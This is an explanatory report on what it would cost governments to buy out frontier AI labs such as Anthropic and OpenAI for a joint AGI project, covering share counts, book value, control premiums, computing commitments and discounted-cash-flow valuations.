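# Valuing frontier AI labs and the public cost of buying out their investors

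## The AI labs, their owners and what a buyout would cover

In a buyout of the frontier AI labs, one government or several acting together would buy the private companies that build the most capable AI systems. The idea is part of a wider discussion about a joint project, an organisation that several governments would own or oversee and that would develop frontier AI in place of private labs. Such a project would usually aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI able to do essentially all economically useful work that people can do. In November 2026 investors valued Anthropic, the maker of Claude, and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, at about $3 trillion together, and much of that value depends on profits that neither company has earned yet.

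*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a working note from the research group Forethought, gives the main reasons for wanting a joint project. A project with a monopoly on AGI development would face less pressure to race, and so have more time to deal with systems that do not behave as their makers intended. Oversight by several governments would also make it harder for any one country to use AGI to dominate the rest. The drawbacks the note lists are bureaucracy, slower innovation and the danger of putting so much power in one organisation.

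The monopoly creates the problem with shareholders. Under the note's scheme, member countries ban frontier training runs (the very large computations that produce new models) outside the project. A lab could keep selling its existing models for a while, but its investors paid mostly for future ones. Governments could impose the ban and pay the owners nothing, if the courts allowed it, compensate them for their loss, or buy the companies outright. Buying also has a practical advantage, because the labs already have the researchers, computing contracts and model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model) that the project would need.

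### Purchase, stake, contract or assets

In a full purchase, the governments buy every share and every other ownership claim, including options and notes that convert into shares. The total they pay is the buyout price. The project then has the whole company, including its cash, customers, debts and promises to suppliers.

A partial stake costs less and may bring very little control. Ten per cent of Anthropic and OpenAI would cost about $300 billion at November's values. Amazon and Google together own 28 per cent of Anthropic but have no votes, as Lichtenberg reported in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (2026). The company's seven founders hold 12.6 per cent of the shares and 50.1 per cent of the votes, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic IPO* (2026). On those figures, the founders could still outvote a government that bought every share they do not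 own.

Under a contract for services, the owners keep the lab and the project pays it to develop models. In Forethought's note, the project hires one or more companies this way and funds training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than they would otherwise be. The labs might have to accept such a contract. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, considers a project under the US government alone and points to the Defense Production Act, which lets the President compel companies to accept contracts for national defence. The Act also gives the President some control over the distribution of scarce materials and facilities. If that covered computing power, the result could come close to nationalisation without any purchase of shares, though Hastings-Woodhouse notes that the feasibility of this is contested, especially without approval from Congress or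 the courts. A contract is the cheapest arrangement at the start, but the contractor still answers to shareholders, keeps the know-how, and may have no serious rival when the contract is up for renewal.

The project could also buy selected assets, such as weights, research code and chips, instead of the company itself. It could then avoid the obligations that come with buying the shares, though a sensible seller would raise the price to cover them. Anthropic, for example, has promised to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033 and at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, "regardless of actual usage", as Lichtenberg quotes from the prospectus. A harder limit on asset purchases is that much of a lab's worth lies in its staff, whom nobody can buy, and in data centres that it rents.

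### Four terms of valuation

Market capitalisation is the share price multiplied by the number of shares, so an imaginary company with 100 million shares at $20 each has a market capitalisation of $2 billion. Book value is assets minus liabilities as the company's accounts record them. If the same company has assets of $900 million and liabilities of $400 million, its book value is $500 million. Enterprise value is the value of the business itself, calculated as the value of the shares plus debt minus cash. With $300 million of debt and $100 million of cash, the company has an enterprise value of $2.2 billion. Present value is what a future payment is worth today after discounting for time and risk. At a discount rate of 10 per cent a year, $110 million due in one year is worth $100 million now.

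The present value of a payment is C / (1 + r)^t, where C is the payment, r the yearly discount rate and t the number of years until it arrives. If the same $110 million comes in ten years instead of one, it is worth only about $42 million today. This matters a good deal for companies whose largest profits, if any, may be many years off.

Even market capitalisation can be ambiguous, because there are two ways to count a company's shares. On 3 December 2026, *Anthropic股价上涨6.3% 创上市以来新高* (2026), in the Chinese business daily 每日经济新闻, put Anthropic at $1.57 trillion with the shares at $118.86, while *Anthropic s'envole de plus de 9%* (2026), on the French markets site ABC Bourse, put it at nearly $2.2 trillion with the shares at about $122. The prices differ by 3 per cent, but the totals differ by 40 per cent. Dividing each total by its share price gives about 13.2 billion shares for the first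 article and 18 billion for the second.

The smaller number appears to cover only existing shares. The larger matches the "fully diluted" count behind the $1.5 trillion value at listing in Technopolis News' *Anthropic reportedly prices IPO at $83 a share, above its range* (2026). That count adds the shares Anthropic would have to issue if everyone entitled to new shares claimed them. According to Lichtenberg, Amazon alone would go from 1.94 billion shares to about 3.48 billion if all its convertible notes became stock. Employee awards presumably make up much of the rest of the added shares. The fully diluted count is the better guide to the cost of a buyout, because the buyer has to settle those claims too. It probably overstates the cost somewhat, since some awards will lapse and people with options must pay to use them.

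### The main developers and their owners

Anthropic and OpenAI are the only leading American labs with their own valuations. Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 and closed that day at $97.17 a share, or about $1.75 trillion (Associated Press, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, ABC News, 2026). OpenAI's valuation of $1.25 trillion comes from a private funding round rather than public trading. The round reportedly brought in $11 billion on 6 November (Deutscher, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*, 2026) and had reached $15 billion six days later (24/7 Wall St., *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation*, 2026).

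In both cases, the sale of a small part of the company sets the price of the whole. Anthropic (2026) reported selling 1.127 billion shares in its listing, about 6 per cent of the fully diluted total, and OpenAI's $15 billion is little more than 1 per cent of its $1.25 trillion valuation. But anyone who thinks Anthropic is overpriced can sell its shares tomorrow, whereas OpenAI's valuation stands until the company next raises money. OpenAI plans to list in 2027, which would remove this difference.

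OpenAI's ownership is also harder to establish. *Who Owns ChatGPT?* (Pritchard, 2026) puts the stake of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that appoints the board, at 26 per cent and Microsoft's at 27 per cent. The Microsoft figure dates from a restructuring in October 2025, when its holding was worth about $135 billion, according to 金融界's *据报微软持有OpenAI约27%股份 投资时估值约1350亿美元* (2026). OpenAI has since raised $122 billion in March 2026 as well as the November money, so both percentages are probably lower now. The Foundation has some protection against this because it holds rights to further shares. These made up about $26.8 billion of the $167 billion that its interests were worth at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026).

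The other large American labs are part of larger companies, and only the parent companies have a market value. Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, was worth $3.3 trillion in the Bloomberg ranking cited in Коммерсантъ's *После IPO Anthropic занял седьмое место среди самых дорогих компаний мира* (2026).

| Developer | Valuation, date and kind | Main owners |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | About $1.75 trillion, 19 November 2026, share price (ABC News) | Amazon 14.6%, Google 13.4%, seven founders 12.6% |
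| OpenAI | $1.25 trillion, November 2026, funding round (Deutscher) | Microsoft about 27% and OpenAI Foundation about 26%, both before the 2026 rounds |
| xAI, inside SpaceX | None of its own since its merger with SpaceX in February 2026; SpaceX about $1.95 trillion, November 2026, share price (ABC News) | SpaceX's shareholders, above all Elon Musk |
| Google DeepMind, inside Alphabet | None of its own; Alphabet $3.3 trillion, November 2026, share price (Коммерсантъ) | Alphabet's shareholders; its founders hold most of the votes |
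| Meta's AI unit | None of its own | Meta's shareholders; Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the votes |
| Mistral (France) | €11.7 billion, September 2025, funding round | Founders, ASML and venture investors |
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba's Qwen team (China) | Outside the reference case | DeepSeek grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer; Alibaba owns Qwen and has invested in Moonshot |

Mistral's valuation is more than a year old, but even if it has risen fivefold since then, the company would be worth less than 3 per cent of Anthropic and OpenAI combined. Buying the Chinese labs would require Beijing's consent, and a price negotiated between governments might depend little on what investors last paid.

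### Pricing a lab inside a parent company

Most of Alphabet's $3.3 trillion value lies outside DeepMind. A buyer would also get Google Search, YouTube, Android, a large cloud business and a stake in Anthropic. Google's 1.77 billion Anthropic shares were worth about $172 billion at the first-day close, so a government that bought both companies at full price would pay for that stake twice.

An appraiser might estimate DeepMind's value by subtracting the value of everything else Alphabet owns from the value of the whole company. Suppose the other businesses and investments are worth $2.8 trillion, a figure chosen only for illustration, which leaves $500 billion for DeepMind. A 10 per cent error in the $2.8 trillion would change the estimate for DeepMind by $280 billion, or 56 per cent, putting it at either $220 billion or $780 billion.

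Valuing DeepMind by comparison with a listed lab works little better. If DeepMind were worth as much as Anthropic, it would account for more than half of Alphabet's value, and Search, YouTube, the cloud business and the Anthropic stake would together be worth about $1.55 trillion. Some investors may value Alphabet that way, but no one can confirm it from the share price.

Better accounts would help only up to a point, because DeepMind and its parent do not deal with each other as independent companies would. DeepMind's Gemini models run inside Google's products and on Google's chips, so the lab's "revenue" depends on what Alphabet decides to credit to it. After a sale, Alphabet would want to keep using Gemini, and the lab's value would depend heavily on the terms on which Alphabet licensed it.

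The same goes for Meta and SpaceX. xAI has a fairly recent price, $250 billion in the February merger, but Musk controlled both sides of that deal. Buying Alphabet and SpaceX whole would avoid the appraisal, but it would cost more than $5 trillion and leave governments owning a search engine and a rocket company. For these labs, a contract or an asset purchase looks much more likely than a buyout.

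### The $3 trillion reference case

The reference case values the two labs at $3 trillion in total, counting Anthropic at its first-day closing value of about $1.75 trillion and OpenAI at $1.25 trillion. This is a round figure for use in a worked example, and several things could change it.

The estimated cost depends partly on the date. Anthropic's shares fell to $73.85 on 25 November and closed at $121.04 on 3 December, according to *Anthropic上演大反转* (2026) from the Chinese technology site 快科技. Assuming 18 billion Anthropic shares and no change in OpenAI's value, buying both labs would have cost about $2.6 trillion on 25 November and $3.4 trillion on 3 December. The share count matters about as much. If only existing shares are counted, Anthropic's part at the first-day close falls to roughly $1.3 trillion and the total to about $2.5 trillion. The reference case also includes no premium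 over the market price, though buyers of whole companies usually pay one.

It also leaves out the labs' contracts for computing power. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's commitments at roughly $800 billion, and Deutscher cites a report of more than $665 billion for OpenAI. Together these come to nearly one and a half times the reference case. Adding them to the buyout price would be a mistake, because they pay for future computing that a joint project would mostly need anyway. In its note, Forethought expects the largest single training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade if present trends continue. But a main argument for a joint project is that it could slow down or stop when a system looked dangerous, and if it had inherited these contracts, it might have to keep paying for idle machines.

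## Market price, book value and the cost of the whole company

The reference case values Anthropic at about $1.75 trillion, based on its share price. A government that thought this too high could point to the company's book value, which is perhaps a seventh as much. Neither figure is a good guide to the cost of buying the whole company. Anthropic is the best example because it is the only leading lab that publishes full accounts of its own.

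### Anthropic's accounts

Before its listing, Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand, according to Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus. The listing nearly doubled its cash. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026) breaks the gross proceeds into about $93.5 billion from the public offering and $26 billion from a separate sale to seven companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. A small part went to earlier shareholders, who planned to sell 23.6 million of the 825 million shares then on offer, according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). If they sold that number at the final price of $83 a share, they received about $2 billion, and Anthropic received roughly $117.5 billion before bankers' fees.

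Anthropic took in about $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and lost $693 million on its operations, but its net loss was $80.7 billion, according to prospectus figures reported in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) attributes $72.4 billion of the net loss to convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can turn into shares.

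Suppose an investor lends a company $10 billion through a note that can be exchanged for shares instead of being repaid. If those shares come to be worth $30 billion, the company may have to record a debt of $30 billion and a loss of $20 billion, although no money has left its bank account. Most of Anthropic's loss arose this way, as investors came to value the company more highly. When a note converts into shares, the debt disappears. Mowshowitz regards Anthropic's notes as already converted for practical purposes.

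The operating figures are a better guide to the business, which roughly breaks even. Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third, on revenue of $17 billion. The third-quarter costs included $5 billion for computing bought at short notice and a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations.

Book value depends heavily on how the notes are counted. If they count as debt, every rise in Anthropic's value increases that debt and lowers book value, which makes book value a strange measure of what the company is worth. If they count as shares, as they do in the $1.75 trillion figure, book value after the listing is roughly $250 billion. This estimate adds the $117.5 billion to the $131 billion and assumes that Anthropic's equipment and the bills its customers haven't yet paid about offset its other debts.

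### What book value leaves out

Almost all of that $250 billion is cash, so the models, staff and customers, which are what a joint project would be buying, have a book value close to zero.

The main reason is how accounting rules treat research. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and development in the first half of 2026, compared with $2.4 billion to serve its customers. American accounting rules generally treat research as a cost of the period in which a company does it, like rent, because its results are uncertain. If the research produces a successful model, the company doesn't go back and record the model as an asset.

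Book value leaves out staff because a company doesn't own them. Anthropic had 5,300 employees at the end of September, and much of what they know, including which experiments failed, exists nowhere else. Book value also leaves out customer relationships that a company has built itself. Rijo reports that Anthropic had more than 11,900 customers that had each brought in at least $100,000 over the previous year, including about 250 that had each brought in more than $10 million.

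These rules change when someone buys the company. A corporate buyer has to estimate what the models and customer relationships are worth, record them as assets, and enter the rest of the price as "goodwill". A company that paid $1.75 trillion for Anthropic would record about $1.5 trillion of assets that were not in Anthropic's own accounts. A low book value is therefore very weak evidence that a lab is worth little.

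A government might argue instead that it should pay only what the lab cost to build. For Anthropic, that cost includes more than investors' money. The company raised $141 billion and kept $131 billion, so it seems to have used up about $10 billion from investors, but customers paid for much of the rest. Operating expenses in the third quarter alone were $17.5 billion. A government starting from nothing would not have that revenue and would need to hire many of the same people.

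### From $183 billion to $2.2 trillion

Market price does include the models and the staff, but it has risen very fast. Anthropic raised money at a valuation of $183 billion in September 2025 and $380 billion in February 2026. By June its valuation had reached $965 billion (Nolan, 2026, *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic*). The offer price of $83 a share valued the company at about $1.5 trillion (Oreskovic, 18 November 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*). The figures below all assume 18 billion shares, the fully diluted count.

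| Date | Approximate value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | $183 billion | Private funding round |
| February 2026 | $380 billion | Private funding round |
| June 2026 | $965 billion | Latest private valuation |
| 18 November 2026 | $1.5 trillion | Offer price, $83 |
| 19 November 2026, opening | $2.01 trillion | First trade, $111.50 |
| 19 November 2026, close | $1.75 trillion | Share price, $97.17 |
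| 25 November 2026 | $1.33 trillion | Share price, $73.85 |
| 3 December 2026 | $2.18 trillion | Share price, $121.04 |

Anthropic's value rose about twelvefold between September 2025 and 3 December 2026. Its revenue grew just as quickly, from $1.38 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $16.96 billion in the same quarter of 2026. At both dates investors were paying 32 or 33 times annual revenue, calculated as four times the third quarter's revenue.

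That multiple may no longer make sense. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that revenue grew by 144 per cent in the second quarter and 47 per cent in the third. Growth of 47 per cent a quarter would still multiply revenue almost fivefold in a year, but price cuts and discounts had already reduced third-quarter revenue by about $600 million. Kahn notes that many customers can also reduce their use or cancel with little or no notice. In June Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come, less than it earned in the next three months.

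The price may also be too high for a joint project because investors are paying for a company that will try to earn as much as it can, including any profits from AGI. Governments that meant to slow development, or to sell access cheaply, would be paying for profits they didn't intend to make. The owners would reply that this is the buyer's choice and no reason for them to accept less.

The price on any one day is also noisy. According to AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026), the shares rose 15.9 per cent on 30 November. That added about $260 billion to the diluted value. From 25 November to 3 December the shares rose 64 per cent, and it's hard to believe the business changed that much in just over a week. An average over several weeks or months would be a more sensible basis for a purchase, though Anthropic has barely traded long enough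 to calculate one.

### OpenAI's reduced target

OpenAI's valuation looks steadier than Anthropic's because OpenAI has no daily share price, but the proposed valuations shifted during negotiations. In September 2026 investors offered to invest at $1.2 trillion, while OpenAI thought it should get at least $1.5 trillion, according to *OpenAI eyes a private round at a $1.5tn valuation* (Dina, 2026). Its previous valuation was $730 billion. OpenAI then sought $30 billion at no less than $1.4 trillion. Investor interest fell short, and the company lowered its target to at most $20 billion at $1.25 trillion, according to *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (EconoTimes, 2026). The smaller round was still unfinished on 1 December.

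Anthropic's share price provides a rough check on the $1.25 trillion figure for OpenAI. OpenAI had revenue of $10 billion in the third quarter, and both companies were growing at about 50 per cent. At its first-day close, Anthropic was worth about 26 times its annual rate of revenue, and the same multiple would make OpenAI worth a little over $1 trillion. Using Anthropic's price on 3 December, OpenAI would be worth about $1.3 trillion, so $1.25 trillion is near the top of that range.

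There are reasons to value OpenAI lower. EconoTimes puts its operating loss at 24 times Anthropic's, which would be nearly $14 billion in one quarter, although the companies' accounting differs. OpenAI also buys more of its own chips and servers, so it has to spend more up front. But it has the larger consumer business, which may be harder for rivals to take away.

A private round is also weak evidence of the company's value because the price reflects only the views of investors who accepted it. Those who thought $1.4 trillion too high did not invest, but in a public market they could have bet against the shares. The new investors may also have received better terms than older shareholders, in which case the price of their shares overstates the value of the rest.

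### A price set by few shares

Anthropic's listing has some of the same weakness. Anthropic sold 1.127 billion shares, which was 8.4 per cent of the 13.4 billion then in existence, according to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026), but only about 6 per cent of the fully diluted count. Most of the other shares are under a lock-up agreement, which temporarily stops their owners from selling.

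When few shares can trade, a small group of keen buyers can set the price for all of them. Holders of locked-up shares who think the price is too high can't sell, so their opinion has little effect on it. Index funds add to demand because they have to buy whatever is in the index they follow. Anthropic will join the Nasdaq-100 on 21 December, and Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a JPMorgan estimate that the funds tracking it will need to buy more than $12 billion of shares. At $120 each, that is about 100 million shares, or 9 per cent of the shares sold in the listing.

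More shares will soon be free to trade. By MarketWatch's count, employees and some other insiders could sell up to 315 million shares on the first day, and four releases between 15 December and 2 February will free another 1.3 billion, bringing the tradable total to about 2.75 billion. A further 1.7 billion will follow shortly after Anthropic reports its 2026 results. MarketWatch's columnist expects the extra supply to push the price down. The shares stood at $88.30 when he wrote and have risen a lot since, but none of the scheduled releases has happened yet.

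The true value is not necessarily lower than the market price. Many of the locked-up owners may think the shares are worth much more than $97 and not want to sell at that price. In the draft prospectus, existing holders contributed less than 3 per cent of the shares on offer. A price set by trading 6 per cent of a company is weak evidence of what the owners of the other 94 per cent would accept. The market price should be a better guide by the middle of 2027, when several billion shares will be free to trade.

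### The premium for control

Buyers of whole companies usually pay more than the market price, often 20 to 40 per cent more. This extra amount is called the control premium. When Elon Musk bought Twitter in 2022, he paid $54.20 a share, 38 per cent above the price before he disclosed his stake.

One explanation is that control is valuable in itself. A person with a hundred shares has to accept whatever the managers do, while the owner of the whole company can replace them, cut costs or merge it with another business. This explanation applies only partly to a joint project, which would strongly want control but might use it in ways that reduced profits.

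The other explanation is that owners value their shares differently. The market price is enough to attract the next seller, but those who keep their shares at that price mostly think they are worth more. To buy every share by agreement, the governments would have to persuade many of these owners to sell too. Anthropic's owners include investors and employees who expect the company to build AGI, and some of them might want far more than 40 per cent.

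A premium of 30 per cent would add $525 billion to the price of Anthropic and $900 billion to the reference case. Governments could avoid little of it by quietly buying shares in the market first. Investors traded 857 million Anthropic shares on the exceptionally busy first day, and even at that pace it would take 21 days of trading to buy 18 billion. The buying would push up the price long before then. A compulsory purchase might avoid the premium, depending on how the courts define market value.

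Even then, the founders would keep their majority of the votes. That majority comes from a special share with no claim on profits, so Anthropic's market value doesn't include it, and the founders could ask a high price to give it up.

### The cash that comes with the company

Whoever buys Anthropic also gets its cash, so the final cost is lower than the price. This matters more than usual here because the company has just raised so much. The new shares are part of the 18 billion, and the money that investors paid for them is in Anthropic's bank account. At the first-day close, the enterprise value works out as follows:

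- Value of the shares: 18 billion × $97.17 = about $1,750 billion
- Convertible notes: nothing to add, because the 18 billion already includes the shares they would become
- Cash: $131 billion + $117.5 billion = about $249 billion
- Enterprise value: $1,750 billion − $249 billion = about $1,501 billion

The calculation leaves out bankers' fees, any ordinary loans, and cash earned or spent since the prospectus. It uses $131 billion for cash before the listing, although Nolan reports $146.6 billion of "liquidity" at the end of September. The larger figure includes a credit line, and Anthropic would owe whatever it borrowed from it.

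The notes are the easiest part to get wrong, because counting them as both shares and debt would make the company look far too expensive, and leaving them out would make it look too cheap. A buyer who starts from the 13.4 billion existing shares gets a value of $1.3 trillion and has to add the notes as debt. Amazon's notes alone would become about 1.54 billion shares, worth $150 billion at the first-day close.

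With a 30 per cent premium, the governments would pay Anthropic's owners about $2.28 trillion and receive $249 billion in cash, for a net cost of roughly $2.03 trillion. At the 3 December share price with no premium, the net cost would be $1.93 trillion. The reference case does not deduct the cash because it measures what the owners receive. The governments would still have to find the full amount first, and they might not have the cash for long.

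### Computing commitments

Anthropic has promised to spend several times its cash on computing. Reported totals range from $475 billion to $900.9 billion, mostly because they include different things and are from different dates.

| Total | What it covers | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| $475 billion | Cloud computing purchases, October filing | Kahn |
| Up to $750 billion | The same purchases plus leases of chips | Kahn |
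| Roughly $800 billion | Overall estimate from the October filing | Mowshowitz |
| $895.4 billion | All purchases and leases, including deals signed after 30 September; filing of 2 November | Rijo |
| $900.9 billion | Purchases and leases, filing of 10 November | EconoTimes |

The October filing left the overall total blank, so reporters had to calculate their own, which probably explains why some reported $750 billion and others $800 billion. Anthropic was also still signing deals, and its commitment to Google alone rose from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion in a week. The best figure is the latest, $900.9 billion, from EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Adding the reported $665 billion or more for OpenAI brings the two labs' commitments to nearly $1.6 trillion, about half of the reference case.

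If governments buy the shares, they take on these promises almost automatically, because Anthropic is still the same legal company and still owes Amazon and Google what it owed them before. Some large contracts let the other side leave or renegotiate when a company changes hands, so a buyer would want to check for such terms. Most of the commitments don't appear in book value or in the enterprise value above, because accountants generally don't record a debt for services that a supplier has yet to provide.

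The payments run over nearly twenty years. Anthropic owes $70.7 billion in the twelve months from 30 September 2026, and $451.6 billion in total by the end of 2030. Its cash after the listing would cover a little over half of that. Nearly all the remaining payments fall due between 2031 and 2045. If the payments are spread evenly within each of these periods, their present value is about $525 billion at a discount rate of 10 per cent, or about $700 billion at 4 per cent. The lower rate probably suits governments better, because they can borrow cheaply and would be expected to pay in full.

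The share price ordinarily already allows for the $700 billion in commitments, because investors knew about them when they bought the shares, so they are not an extra cost. The contracts may even be worth having. According to the prospectus, the computing that Anthropic bought at short notice in the third quarter cost "significantly more" than comparable computing under its long contracts. As long as that is true, a buyer of the company gets computing at less than the going rate.

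That could change if the joint project had a monopoly. Once governments had banned everyone else from training frontier models, demand for computing would probably fall, and so would its price. The project would still be bound by contracts signed when several labs were competing for the same chips. A pause would make this worse, since the payments average about $117 billion a year from October 2027 to the end of 2030. The project could recover some of the money by renting out the machines or running existing models for customers, but its own monopoly would have weakened the rental market.

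Renegotiating the contracts as part of the purchase would make sense because Amazon and Google are large shareholders as well as suppliers. At the first-day close, Amazon's existing shares were worth about $189 billion and its contract at least $110 billion. The governments could offer a better price for the shares in return for the right to cancel some of the computing, and Amazon might well accept if it could find other customers for its data centres.

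## Pricing profits from AGI that may never come

Anthropic's share price reflects investors' combined guess about profits that are mostly years away. A government that distrusted that price would need to make its own estimate. The standard method is discounted cash flow, which adds up the present value of all the cash a business is expected to produce for its owners.

### From a forecast to a price

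The formula extends the present-value calculation to many years:

Value = C₁ / (1 + r) + C₂ / (1 + r)² + … + Cₙ / (1 + r)ⁿ + T / (1 + r)ⁿ

Each C is now one year's cash flow, r is again the discount rate, and n is the last year that the valuer forecasts separately. T, the terminal value, covers all cash flows after year n. If cash flow grows at a steady rate g from then on, T is the cash flow in year n + 1 divided by (r − g).

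Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor at New York University, valued Anthropic two days after it filed its prospectus. He started from the company's "most likely pathway" and invited readers to choose their own (Damodaran, 2026, *The Anthropic Prospectus Arrives*). 金融界's *“幼儿园小朋友”要冲万亿营收？* (2026) gives his main figures. He expects revenue near $1 trillion in 2036, an operating margin of 27.5 per cent, and three dollars of extra yearly revenue for each dollar invested. With a discount rate of 9.74 per cent, he arrives at a value of $1.48 trillion, or about $82 per fully diluted share, a dollar below the eventual offer price.

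Cash flow, in the teaching slides of Damodaran, is expected earnings minus the reinvestment needed for growth. A rough reconstruction shows how his inputs lead to a price. It needs a few more assumptions: a tax rate of 25 per cent, growth of 3.5 per cent a year after 2036, and 2026 revenue of about $55 billion that then grows at a constant rate. The margin rises evenly to its final level by 2031. The years after 2036 then work out as follows:

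- Revenue in 2037: $1,000 billion × 1.035 = $1,035 billion
- Operating profit at 27.5 per cent: about $285 billion
- Profit after tax: about $213 billion
- Reinvestment: $35 billion of extra revenue ÷ 3 = about $12 billion
- Cash flow: about $202 billion
- Terminal value in 2036: $202 billion ÷ (0.0974 − 0.035) = about $3.2 trillion
- Present value of that sum: $3.2 trillion ÷ 1.0974¹⁰ = about $1.28 trillion

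The ten years from 2027 to 2036 account for only about $200 billion of the total of about $1.47 trillion, because Anthropic would spend much of its early profit on growth. The total's close match with Damodaran's figure is partly luck, since his yearly path may differ and a full valuation also adds cash and subtracts debt. But in any reasonable version, most of the value comes from after 2036, a period nobody knows much about. In this version, the share is 87 per cent.

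Small changes to the inputs therefore change the total a great deal. Raising the discount rate by two percentage points cuts it by about a third. With everything else unchanged, the reconstruction gives about $2.2 trillion using Damodaran's best case for 2036 revenue ($1.5 trillion) and about $350 billion using his worst ($200 billion).

Even that worst case assumes Anthropic does fairly well. Its annualized revenue in the third quarter was already $68 billion, so $200 billion in 2036 would be about three times as much. A company that ran out of money, or lost its customers to a better model, would do far worse.

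Valuers often account for such a collapse separately, by multiplying the estimated value by the company's chance of survival. Damodaran's reported inputs include no chance of failure. He does discuss default, noting that Anthropic's bond rating is BB+, one step below investment grade, and that its large cash balance reduces the risk. A 10 per cent chance of a failure that left shareholders with nothing would lower his estimate by about $150 billion.

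Damodaran's margin has some support in the accounts. Computing costs fell from more than 250 per cent of revenue to 48 per cent, and the company's other expenses also grew more slowly than its sales. His growth forecast is harder to support, given the third-quarter slowdown. He also points out himself that five customers bring in a quarter of revenue and that companies may cut AI spending in a recession.

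### Morningstar's three cases

The investment research firm Morningstar reached a similar total using a different method. In *Anthropic: We See the Stock as Undervalued in the IPO Pricing Range*, its analyst Khan (2026) valued the shares at $92 each, or $1.7 trillion for the company, and added a bull case and a bear case. The last column below applies his growth rates to 2026 revenue of $55 billion.

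| Case | Value per share | Value of the company | Yearly growth, 2027 to 2031 | Implied revenue in 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bull | $188 | $3.4 trillion | Over 60% | Over $570 billion |
| Base | $92 | $1.7 trillion | 47% | About $380 billion |
| Bear | $25 | About $0.45 trillion | 22% | About $150 billion |

In the bull case, Anthropic takes customers from OpenAI and receives 12 per cent of the world's spending on software and IT services by 2031. In the bear case it receives 3 per cent, because companies adopt AI slowly and rivals give away good models. The bull value is more than seven times the bear value. When trading began, Khan kept the $92 estimate and rated its uncertainty "Very High" (*Anthropic: We Maintain Our Fair Value on First Day of Trading*, 2026).

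None of the three cases includes AGI. Khan discusses it separately as a "fast takeoff", in which AI improves itself and progress speeds up sharply. He takes the possibility seriously, partly because METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic's pace of progress had roughly doubled in a year and attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI. Khan thinks even $3.4 trillion could be too low if this acceleration continued and spread well beyond coding.

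The bankers who prepared the listing used a shorter method, applying a multiple to the revenue that Anthropic projected for 2028 (Wang, 2026, *Anthropic IPO valuation hinges on $190-200 billion 2028 revenue forecast, sources say*). The eventual offer price valued the company at nearly eight times that revenue. This method still depends on an implicit forecast for 2036, because nobody would pay eight times revenue without expecting large profits later. Anthropic's projection is also well above the figure of about $120 billion that Khan's base case implies for 2028.

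Profit margins matter as much as sales. PitchBook (2026), a firm that collects data on private companies, estimates that Anthropic would need revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030 and a gross margin of 40 to 50 per cent to justify its $965 billion valuation of last June. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of providing the service. If the margin is below 35 per cent, PitchBook's estimate of fair value falls by 70 to 81 per cent.

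Damodaran, Morningstar and the stock market all arrived somewhere near $1.5 trillion, but their agreement is weak evidence for that figure because both valuers already knew roughly what investors were paying. Anthropic was valued at $1.4 trillion on one private market when Damodaran published, according to 金融界. A valuer whose first attempt gives $300 billion or $8 trillion will probably look for a mistake, and with inputs this uncertain it is easy to find one.

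### Phalippou's objection

Ludovic Phalippou, a finance professor at Oxford, thinks the exercise is pointless. In *Anthropic at $1.4 Trillion?*, Phalippou (2026) values the company at under $1 billion and says he has no cash flow model behind that figure. Anthropic held more than a hundred times that much in cash before its listing. His valuation is easier to read as a refusal to pay for profits that nobody can forecast than as a literal estimate, which would make sense only if the computing commitments were going to use up the cash and the value of the business too.

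Phalippou mainly argues that the inputs matter far more than the mathematics. Forecasting an electricity company's cash flows may be reasonable, but Anthropic's are harder to forecast because its main product barely existed a few years ago and the best model can come from a different company every few months. To be worth $1.4 trillion at 25 times earnings, Anthropic would need yearly profits of $56 billion, which would require $280 billion of revenue if it kept 20 per cent of its sales as profit. Phalippou accepts that it might manage this, or do much better, but he asks for evidence that would let anyone put a probability on it.

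That calculation understates the profit Anthropic would need, because it ignores the return investors would want for waiting. If they had to hold the shares until 2036 and wanted 9.74 per cent a year, the company would have to be worth about $3.5 trillion by then. At the same multiple, its yearly profit would have to be about $142 billion.

Phalippou also doubts that Anthropic could keep such profits. Chip makers, cloud companies and electricity suppliers may take much of the money, and the labs may have to keep replacing expensive machines to keep up. In March 2026 only 22 points separated the four leading developers on Arena, a public ranking of models, from Anthropic at 1,503 to OpenAI at 1,481. Customers can also export what Claude has learned about them and give it to a competitor.

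In *Chasing New Frontiers*, Khan (2026) partly answers this by arguing that companies have paid extra for the best software for more than twenty years and that each new ability of the models brings in new spending. He expects Anthropic's research and its long computing contracts to keep its returns above the cost of capital for ten years. That is a confident forecast in this industry, but in the reconstruction of Damodaran's valuation, nearly all of the value comes from the years after that.

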